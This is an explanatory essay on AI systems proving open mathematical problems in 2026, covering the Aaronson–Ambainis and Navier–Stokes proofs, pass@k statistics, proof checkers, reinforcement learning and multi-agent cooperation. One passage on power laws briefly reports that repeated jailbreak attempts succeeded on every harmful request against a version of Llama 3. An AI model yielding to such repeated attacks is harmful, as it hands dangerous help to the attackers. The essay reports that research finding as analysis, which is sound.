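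The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced on November 6 that its research system had proved the conjecture. The system ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. PSI then gave the system related open problems, and it improved the result twice while working on them. Lean accepted both the first proof and the final version.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says that Fourier analysts and graduate students had built research programmes around the conjecture. He had expected to find it among OpenAI's October results and assumed OpenAI had tried it. If so, a longer run, a better model or PSI's software may explain why this attempt succeeded. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much of the work to attribute to the software and how much to the model.

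The accounts also differ over whom to credit. PSI says that its system found the proof. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) says that David Turturean of PSI discovered it using the system and the model. Aaronson congratulates Turturean, his colleague Jim Halverson, the company and Claude. "Discovered" could mean that Turturean suggested ideas, or just that he started the run and recognised that the output was a proof.

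People certainly helped afterwards. InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Halverson checked the proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan studied the Lean version. With some help from Anthropic's public models, Blanc and his colleagues wrote an exposition that divides the argument into four main steps. They had proved a special case of the conjecture's prediction themselves in August.

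The proof builds on ideas from several mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The exposition compares one step with a conjecture of Lovett and Zhang and another with a lemma of Reimer's. But the Stanford team told PSI that the proof also extends this earlier work, which suggests that the system did more than find and combine the right papers.

No account mentions a person giving the system a mathematical idea during the three days. The system therefore seems to have produced the proof alone or under light supervision.

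### Automation or assistance?

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof is the strongest evidence of the three for automation. The question was precise and already published, which left little for people to add, and the system answered it in days. Aaronson thinks people would very probably have found a proof given some more years, so the result is better evidence that machines can replace expert work than that they can go beyond it.

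The Yang–Mills proof may turn out to be stronger evidence, since the problem was more famous and the proof far longer. For now, it shows that a machine can complete an enormous construction, though experts must still check that it is the right one.

The Riemann proof is the best evidence for AI as an assistant to mathematicians. It suggests that one good mathematician with a model can do what the whole profession couldn't, even in areas the mathematician doesn't know well. But Claude did almost all of the work, measured in pages or lemmas, while Alpöge made a few decisions about direction. A model that can prove hard lemmas may or may not be able to learn to make those decisions.

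The most informative test would be to give the same model the October papers and the Riemann hypothesis, without Alpöge's guidance. It would have to be a version trained before the proof came out, because a later one might reproduce the proof from memory. A single failure wouldn't settle much, because a model can take a bad direction on one attempt and a good one on the next. Anthropic could run the test many times and use the number of successes as a rough measure of how much Alpöge's guidance helped.

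## How much is gained by running many independent attempts?

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so if one run fails to find a proof, another may succeed. A simple way to use more computing is therefore to run many independent copies on the same problem and keep any correct proof. This works very well on problems the model solves occasionally, provided there is a way to identify the correct proof, but it helps much less on problems the model almost never solves.

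### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is about 50% for 693 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. For any small p, it takes about 0.7/p attempts to get an even chance and 3/p to get a 95% chance, so a problem with a p ten times smaller needs ten times as many attempts.

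In practice nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k by making N attempts, counting the C successes, and calculating the share of all possible selections of k attempts that include at least one success. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts succeed, 56 of the 252 possible selections of 5 attempts contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

### Problems of different difficulty

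A list of problems has many different values of p, and putting the average into the formula gives far too rosy an answer. A common way to describe the spread is the Beta(a, b) distribution, in which the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

A small a means that many problems have success rates close to zero. If a problem drawn from this distribution has already resisted i attempts, the next attempt fails with probability (b + i)/(a + b + i). Multiplying these probabilities together for the first k attempts gives the share of problems still unsolved. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that for large k this is close to

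Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × k^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. The part in front doesn't depend on k, so the unsolved share falls as k to the power −a.

With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the average success rate is 23%. The table compares this list with one where every problem has a 23% success rate.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, Beta(0.3, 1) | Unsolved, every p = 23% |
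|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 44% | 7% |
| 100 | 22% | almost none |
| 1,000 | 11% | almost none |
| 10,000 | 6% | almost none |

On the mixed list, halving the unsolved share always takes ten times as many attempts, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. The next attempt has about a 1 in 38 chance of success after 10 failures, and about a 1 in 3,300 chance after 1,000.

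If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is exactly zero, no number of attempts will help. A model that gives every token some probability could in principle produce any proof by luck, but with 100,000 tokens to choose from, random typing would produce a particular 1,000-token proof once in 10^5000 tries, which is zero for practical purposes. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) points out that failed attempts alone can't show that p is zero. If p were 0.001, 3,000 attempts in a row would still all fail about 5% of the time.

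### What happened when people tried it

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) gave several models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of school contest problems, counting only final answers, the even smaller Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

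Brown and colleagues found that a power law often described how the success rate grew with the number of attempts, though it fitted poorly on problems in Lean. This was puzzling because the chance of total failure on any one problem falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the chance of total failure on each problem did fall exponentially, and that the power law came from a concentration of very hard problems near p = 0, as in the table above. They also proved that, under mild conditions, independent attempts produce a power law only when there is such a concentration.

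Their explanation also covers an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to trick models into answering harmful requests, the success rate against one version of Llama 3 rose faster than any power law. The attacks on that model worked for every request within the permitted number of tries, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

You can forecast the benefit of many attempts from a much smaller number by fitting a distribution to the success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 10,000 times less computing than fitting the power law directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to more attempts than anyone has made. But these forecasts depend on the shape of the distribution near zero, where there is the least data.

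For the same reason, the 9% success rate of OpenAI's October release is weak evidence of what more attempts would achieve. Suppose the model had attempted each of the 4,000 problems once. If its chance of success varied across problems according to a Beta(0.1, 1) distribution, 100 attempts at each would solve about 40% of them. If it followed Beta(1, 10), 100 attempts would solve 91%. If the model always solved the same 9% and could never solve the rest, more attempts would add nothing. In all three cases, the expected success rate after one attempt is about 9%. OpenAI could find out which case is closest by rerunning the model on a sample of the problems it failed to solve.

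### Why the checker matters so much

Suppose again that p = 0.001, and that a grader passes every correct proof but also 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the model writes 100 correct proofs and 99,900 wrong ones. The grader passes all the correct proofs and about 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proofs are right. More attempts produce more accepted proofs of both kinds but don't change this percentage. For 99% of accepted proofs to be right, the grader would have to pass no more than about 1 wrong proof in 100,000.

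Language models are far less accurate than this on average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of graders, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to a set of contest problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. With that grader and p = 0.001, about 1 accepted proof in 400 would be right. The best graders of late 2026 are probably much better, but research proofs are much harder to grade than contest solutions.

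Adding more judges to a majority vote doesn't necessarily help separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested majority voting among language-model judges on contest problems. Going from one vote to nine raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong proof, a majority of nine will accept it about 73% of the time.

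Another method that takes little compute is to choose the answer that most attempts agree on. Brown and colleagues tried this, and also tried choosing answers with a model trained to score them. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best of these selection methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts. It also doesn't help with most theorems, because every attempt at a proof ends with the same statement.

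Errors can also go unnoticed when the same flawed checker is used both to select answers and to measure progress. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) selected programs with one set of tests and scored them with a more thorough set, which revealed wrong programs that had passed the first.

Lean largely removes this difficulty. Its kernel accepts practically no invalid proofs, so one correct proof among a million bad ones is enough, and finding it requires no mathematical judgment. If the Lean statements match the intended theorems, every increase in pass@k means more theorems proved. This is a large part of why formal proof suits machines so well. A machine could be an excellent prover even if it produced 999 wrong proofs for every right one, a rate that would make a human mathematician useless.

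### Copies of one model share its blind spots

A thousand copies of a model are much less varied than a thousand mathematicians. The copies make their random choices independently, so the pass@k formula is correct for a given problem and prompt. But they all have the same knowledge and tendencies, so if one copy has no chance of finding an approach, neither do the others. One copy's failure is therefore evidence that the rest will fail too.

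In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) reports that an older DeepSeek prover solved 42 of 244 Lean problems with 32 attempts per problem, and still 42 with 64 attempts. When Burton varied how the attempts began, mainly by supplying different opening tactics, the prover solved 60.

The kind of variety mattered. With 16 attempts per problem, the varied openings raised the number of problems solved from 38 to 55. Rewording the instructions left it at 38, and adding irrelevant comments lowered it to 25. Most of the gains came on problems that other provers solved easily, and none on the 117 they had failed to solve in ordinary sampling. Another prover did worse with the varied openings. In other tests, the original prover solved about 49% of the same problems with 32 attempts, far more than in Burton's tests, so some of the gain may come from fixing a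 poor set-up.

Still, varying the approach generally makes sense because different methods may solve different problems. Suppose each attempt with method A has a 0.001 chance of solving any problem in one half of a list and no chance of solving the rest, while method B has the same chance on the other half and none on the first. If you spend 3,000 attempts per problem on method A, you solve about 48% of the list. If you spend 1,500 on each method, you solve about 78%. The same reasoning applies to asking half the copies to prove a statement and half to refute it.

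Using different models also helps, but the gain is limited. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Outside mathematics, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best model scored 90.5% and a majority vote only 84.3%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those right answers were surely lucky guesses, but the gap shows how much a mixed group could gain from a reliable checker, which is available in formal mathematics but not in law.

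### Does reinforcement learning widen what a model can solve?

Researchers also use pass@k to study how reinforcement learning changes a model. Reinforcement learning clearly makes correct solutions more likely, but researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that the base model (the model after pretraining) could not.

An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem on a list. After training, it has a 50% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and can no longer solve the rest.

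| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

A model trained with reinforcement learning is far better than its base model when each gets only a few attempts, but the base model can solve more problems when both get many. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, only made the model better at finding solutions it could already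 produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve.

One cause is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so training seldom reinforces solutions to problems that the base model rarely solves. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the model and can make it lose those solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses were concentrated on such problems, and that keeping the model close to its original behaviour on them preserved the solutions.

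The main objection to these curves is that the base model may have been guessing. Answers on AIME, an American school contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would get a given problem right within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a correct answer only if a language model also judged the reasoning correct. On two years of AIME problems, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts, but it showed no gain on the set where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap. Yue and colleagues had also read some of the base model's solutions to hard problems, and most of those problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

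Guessing doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning can help at few attempts but hurt at many, because the same pattern appears in Lean, where a lucky final answer doesn't count without a valid proof. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, applied standard reinforcement learning to a Lean prover that had already learned from example proofs. The prover improved a lot at up to 16 attempts, but at large numbers of attempts it did worse than before this training.

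It isn't inevitable either. He et al. found that training mostly reinforced correct proofs that were already likely, so they rewarded rare correct proofs more and likely ones less. In their final run, the share of held-out theorems proved within 128 attempts rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. On the 244 problems that Burton used, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. *CurveRL* (2026), which changes how much weight training gives to each problem, beat the base model in 9 of 10 comparisons, with up to 1,024 attempts.

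Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of training giving a model a new ability, in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a family of programming puzzles that a small model couldn't solve in 128 attempts, and standard training didn't help. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then it quickly learned to solve nearly all of them. This would be harder to do in Lean, where a proof either passes or fails, though a system could give partial credit for proving useful lemmas.

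Showing a model a few worked solutions can have a similar effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that standard training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When the models were shown a few solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before training, pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above the base models. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues about learning from a stronger model, so it isn't evidence that a model can learn to solve a wider range of problems without outside help.

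Results also depend on what the model knows beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in new ways if it already has each skill. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found no improvement unless the model had also seen some examples of combined skills. To reconcile these findings, Qu suggests that having the skills isn't enough if the model never happens to produce a complete solution during training. In Qu's experiments with small models, a modest number of combined examples was enough for learning to start.

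The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it directly followed pretraining, but slightly lowered pass@32 when it followed training on worked examples. However, 32 attempts are too few to settle the dispute, because in many of the earlier tests the base model caught up only with more attempts.

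On balance, the sceptics are right about standard training with pass-or-fail rewards, but wrong if they think no training can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. These experiments used small models, and nobody has published similar curves for the models that solved open problems in 2026.

Even if reinforcement learning only made a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, it could still make a prohibitively expensive search affordable. Suppose an attempt costs $100, the low end of the estimates for the October results. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.000001 of succeeding, a 95% chance of a proof would cost about $300 million. If training raised p to 0.001, the same chance would cost about $300,000.

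## What do thousands of cooperating copies add, and what limits their output?

Unlike independent copies, cooperating copies of a model can use each other's results, so a lemma proved by one copy can help the others even if that copy gets stuck. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating copies to settle the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody has published a test of how much the cooperation contributed. Small experiments suggest that cooperation helps on long proofs, but it can speed up a single proof only so much because some steps depend on earlier ones. Over a year of work on many problems, a shortage of good problems and human readers would probably limit output more than a shortage of computers.

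### The problem and the version OpenAI solved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (high for honey, low for water) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a bit of fluid as it moves. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, means the fluid doesn't compress.

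Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup or singularity. No real fluid can do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations sometimes stop describing fluids. The official prize problem offers four statements and asks for a proof of any one of them:

- A and B: with no outside force, a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. A is about unlimited space, and B is about a box where fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side.
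- C and D: in the same two settings, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.

OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite even as the speed grows without limit.

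This is hard because the force f must be smooth. You can make almost any flow obey the equation, even one that blows up, by calculating all the other terms and letting f make up the difference. But when the flow blows up, f usually becomes infinite as well, so you have only built the blowup into the force. In OpenAI's flow, the other terms grow enormous but cancel almost exactly, which leaves a smooth force.

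The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had opened this route. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, describes their strategy as building a flow in stages, each adding a much finer ripple closer to the time of the blowup. Each ripple must be fairly large but require only a tiny correction to the force, so that the flow gets rougher with each stage while the force stays under control. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 2023 the pair had used such methods to get a blowup in a version of the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The remaining hurdle was to make the force smooth.

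Many experts were unhappy with the version of the Navier-Stokes problem that OpenAI solved, which includes an outside force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that experts usually write the problem without the force and had assumed that it made no difference. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls the force a controversial loophole, but says the proof still seems eligible for the prize. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, says that experts expected the forced version to be much easier. OpenAI's theorem left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

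### From 100 agents to 10,000

On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It decided to try the model behind the October release, which was still in training, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

OpenAI divided the agents into groups, and each agent could send messages to others in its group. The agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups got A and B, and others got C and D, so agents were working on both possible answers.

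OpenAI also set some problems it expected to be easier. One was whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force, and nearly 100 agents working together for about 50 hours proved that they can. This surprised OpenAI and made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target. Staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to work from.

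Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through. Guided by the shared ideas, a group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

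The Euler proof took about 100 × 50 = 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took at most 10,000 × 88 = 880,000, or about a century of work for one agent. The real number is probably lower, because many of the agents joined late. If the Euler run took the first 50 hours and the full group worked only for the remaining 38, the total was about 380,000 agent-hours.

The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. Over 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens a second per agent, several times faster than most people read. They sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens. That is about the length of a short book, so the agents did most of their work alone.

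OpenAI hasn't published an exact cost. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This fits the estimate of several million dollars that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, gave Quanta Magazine. However, the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra.

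The other 170 billion tokens went to the remaining problems, and OpenAI didn't announce a solution to any other Millennium problem that week. This is only weak evidence that the agents couldn't have solved those problems, since OpenAI took agents off them before the work was finished.

### The credit dispute and a stronger result

The rumours turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, using Claude and Codex, and on August 15 they found a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published the result on September 7, hours before OpenAI's announcement.

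Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about his and Alpöge's progress and taken up the same method. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that he also asked whether their private Codex sessions had helped OpenAI. He said that OpenAI had offered him authorship of a paper on its result without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. OpenAI denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, and recognised that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem. It said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have improved its models, but that it couldn't rule this out.

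The mathematics doesn't settle whether a leak helped OpenAI's agents. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck says that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from theirs, but the magazine notes that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. The agents could have found that method without a leak, because statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem mention an outside force and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their papers. The rumour still helped, because it prompted OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on problems of this kind. A company is far more willing to do that if it thinks someone has just solved one.

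On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no force. This would refute A and imply C, since a force of zero counts as smooth. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the proof builds an approximate solution numerically, then uses rigorous estimates to show that an exact one exists nearby. The proof comes with a Lean version of about 600,000 lines, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that this version assumes the numerical part, which the pair hadn't yet released. Until they release it, the Lean check shows only that the theorem follows if the numerical solution has the properties they describe. Their separate proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force, written with Matei Coiculescu,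 has a readable version and a Lean one.

Two mathematicians using AI may have gone further than 10,000 agents had about ten weeks earlier. This doesn't show that the large group was unnecessary, because the mathematicians had later models and haven't said how much computing they used.

### Why sharing results can help

Suppose a proof has ten steps, each building on the one before, and an agent has a one in ten chance of finding any given step on one try. An agent that gets a single try at each step completes the proof with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If 10,000 such agents work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a million.

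If the agents share each correct step as soon as one of them finds it, the chance that at least one of only 50 agents finds a given step in one round of tries is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Their chance of finishing all ten steps in ten rounds is about 95%.

Most of this improvement comes from saving correct steps and building on them, which a lone agent could also do if it could recognise a correct step. It would keep trying the first step until it succeeded, then move on to the second, and would finish after about 100 tries on average. In this example, the other agents only cut the time from about 100 rounds to ten.

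Real groups may have other advantages. A group can divide up a proof that is too long for one agent to keep in view, and it can pursue several approaches at once. But agents that read each other's work may all settle on the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a many-agent system for research mathematics, warns that when many candidates are variants of one idea, a rarer and genuinely different approach may disappear before anyone explores it properly. Keeping OpenAI's groups separate probably reduced this risk, at least until staff pooled the groups' ideas.

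No published comparison isolates what cooperation added to the Navier–Stokes proof. Within four days, OpenAI increased the number of agents, gave them the Euler proof, pooled their ideas and upgraded the model. To separate the effect of cooperation from the other changes, it could run 10,000 agents on the final model with the Euler proof and the same 130 billion tokens, but without letting them communicate. Each trial would cost millions of dollars, and a single success or failure, with or without communication, could be luck. Running the comparison on dozens of less famous problems would be cheaper.

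### Experiments with smaller groups

The smaller experiments give some support to the idea that building on earlier work is better than starting again. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) compared two ways to use the same number of model calls on a problem from the 2025 Putnam contest for undergraduates. The agent finished in five rounds when it revised its proof in response to feedback, while independent attempts hadn't produced a proof after ten. The comparison covered only one problem, and it shows the benefit of saving progress rather than of cooperating, because no group was involved.

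The agents in Danus, one of the systems Liu describes, work together. A main agent plans the work and assigns a small problem to each worker, but does no mathematics itself. When a worker proves something, a separate verifier checks it. Accepted statements become "facts" in a shared graph that records which facts depend on which. Other workers can then use a fact without rereading its proof. If someone finds a mistake in a fact, the system removes that fact and everything that depends on it.

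Liu's team tested Danus on a problem about matroids, which generalize the idea of independence in geometry and algebra. A mathematician had just solved the problem and delayed posting his paper so the team could try it. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress alone, and three runs of Rethlas, the single-prover system described earlier, failed. Danus solved it with seven workers in about five days. It proved 3,157 facts, of which the final proof needed only 499.

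Liu didn't match the amount of computing used by the systems being compared, so Danus may have won partly because it used more. *Stellar Colosseum* has the same weakness, and acknowledges that compute-matched tests are needed to separate the effect of better organisation from that of more computing.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares ways to spend a fixed budget of agents. Several separate teams did better than either one big team or the same number of agents working alone. The reason is partly statistical. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 independent agents will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten teams about 1.5. Ten teams of ten therefore do better than 100 agents working alone if teamwork raises the average score by more than one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. With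 one team of 100, there is no other team's result to use if that team goes wrong. The study had only 10 or 11 team runs per task, and fewer for big teams, so it is weak evidence about groups of 10,000.

*Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent on a task outside mathematics. The team met both targets in 19 of 20 runs, while the single agent met them in nine.

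Agents may not cooperate much even when they can. In *Agent Hunt* (2026), agents translating mathematics into a formal language could offer bounties for proofs of statements they needed. Of the 393 bounties collected, 279 went to the agent that had offered them and only 114 (29%) to a different one. Another 312 bounties were for statements that still had no proof when the experiment ended.

### Steps that have to wait for other steps

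However well agents cooperate, they can't do everything at the same time. If a share s of the work has to happen one step at a time, and N copies can divide the rest perfectly, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the steps that must be done in sequence limit how much adding agents can speed up a proof. Suppose a proof would take one agent 100 hours, and one of those hours consists of steps that must follow one another. Then 10,000 agents can do the other 99 hours of work in about 36 seconds, but they still need the full hour for the sequential steps. The proof takes just over an hour, so 10,000 agents are only about 99 times as fast as one.

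| Share that must be done in order | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

*FormaTheoria* (2026) provides a rare measurement of how much parallel work speeds up proof writing. Its agents wrote a Lean proof of Glauberman's Z* theorem, a result about finite groups, first in sequence and then with up to ten provers at once. Working in parallel cut the time from 51.4 hours to 12.3, a speedup of 4.2, but used 45.7% more tokens. If all ten provers were available throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 15% of the work had to be done in sequence, which would limit the speedup to about 6.5 however many provers were added. The longest-running prover took 7.6 hours.

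Danus's graph gives another estimate. It contained 3,157 facts, in chains at most 54 facts deep. If every fact took equally long to prove, even unlimited workers could have produced them all at most about 58 times as fast as one worker.

Agents can sometimes avoid waiting for an earlier step by assuming it is true and starting on the next one. In Lean, they can leave `sorry` in place of the missing proof. But this requires knowing what the intermediate statements should be, and *FormaTheoria* supplied them in advance. When agents are looking for a new proof, they often can't guess a step until they have seen the one before it, so discovery may not speed up as much as formalization does.

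The serial limit applies to each theorem separately, so 10,000 copies working on 10,000 unrelated problems can do about 10,000 times as much as one copy. A faster model shortens the steps that must be done in sequence, which adding copies can't do.

### A year of proofs for $100 million

To roughly estimate yearly output, suppose a company spends $100 million, about 15 times the estimated price of the Navier–Stokes effort, on running the model behind the October release. Assume also that each attempt costs between $100 and $1,000, that failures cost as much as successes, and that 9.3% of attempts produce a result, as in October. The October results averaged about 1.94 manuscripts each.

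| | At $1,000 per attempt | At $100 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Results | 9,300 | 93,000 |
| Manuscripts | 18,000 | 180,000 |

Mathematicians publish very roughly 100,000 papers a year. On these assumptions, $100 million would buy between a fifth of the profession's yearly output and nearly twice that output, measured only by number of papers. The same money would pay for about 15 efforts on the scale of Navier–Stokes, with no guarantee that any would succeed.

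This count does not measure how much each paper matters. Many human papers contain modest results, while many of the October manuscripts settle questions that experts had failed to answer for years. However, human papers also supply the definitions and conjectures that later work needs.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that by 2030 the organisation that trained a leading model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work at human speed in 2.4 months. His range was 0.4 million to 10 million years. Each copy would work about five times as fast as a person, so about 1.8 million copies would be running at once, 180 times as many as OpenAI used in the group that solved Navier–Stokes.

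If there are 100,000 research mathematicians, 1.8 million years of work is 18 years of work by the whole profession. But 18 years of labour done in 2.4 months wouldn't necessarily produce 18 years of mathematics. Later work builds on earlier work, so the serial limit applies to fields as well as to single proofs. Steinhardt's forecast also covers only how much work the copies could do, not whether there would be enough good problems to give them.

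### What would run out first

In September, computing was scarce enough that OpenAI took agents off other famous problems. It limits work on ordinary open problems much less. To spend the whole $100 million, a company would need the 100,000 to a million problems assumed in the table above, which is 25 to 250 times as many as the 4,000 or so on OpenAI's October list. Its success rate might also fall once it had used up the neglected problems.

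Models could write their own problems, and the supply of true statements to prove is unlimited, but judging which ones matter is harder. In one of Liu's examples, Rethlas took just under five hours to find a counterexample to a conjecture about certain polynomials attached to matroids. It stopped once it had done what the prompt asked. Human mathematicians then turned its construction into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture. A company that counts only answers to its prompts would miss such follow-up results, which may also be the best source of new problems.

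The supply of problems also depends on trust. Tao feared that mathematicians would keep their promising ideas private, and Buckmaster's experience gives them another reason to do so.

In the Navier–Stokes case, finding the proof took 88 hours and checking it took 17. But a Lean proof doesn't certify every line of the paper that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points to an estimate in OpenAI's paper that is stronger than its Lean version, so a person still needs to check that step of the written argument, even if the Lean theorem is correct.

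People read far more slowly than agents write. Alpöge and Buckmaster had their Euler proof on August 15 and a Lean check a week later, but they were still trying to make the proof readable in early September. When they had to publish early, Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians weren't learning much from OpenAI's proof either. Tao sees solving such problems as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

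If an expert needs a week to read each manuscript, 18,000 manuscripts would occupy about 375 experts full-time for a year, and 180,000 would occupy 3,750. The profession could find that many people, but not necessarily the right specialists for each paper. The number of manuscripts could keep rising without enough readers, but mathematicians would find it harder to choose the next problems well.

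## How can machine-written proofs be checked?

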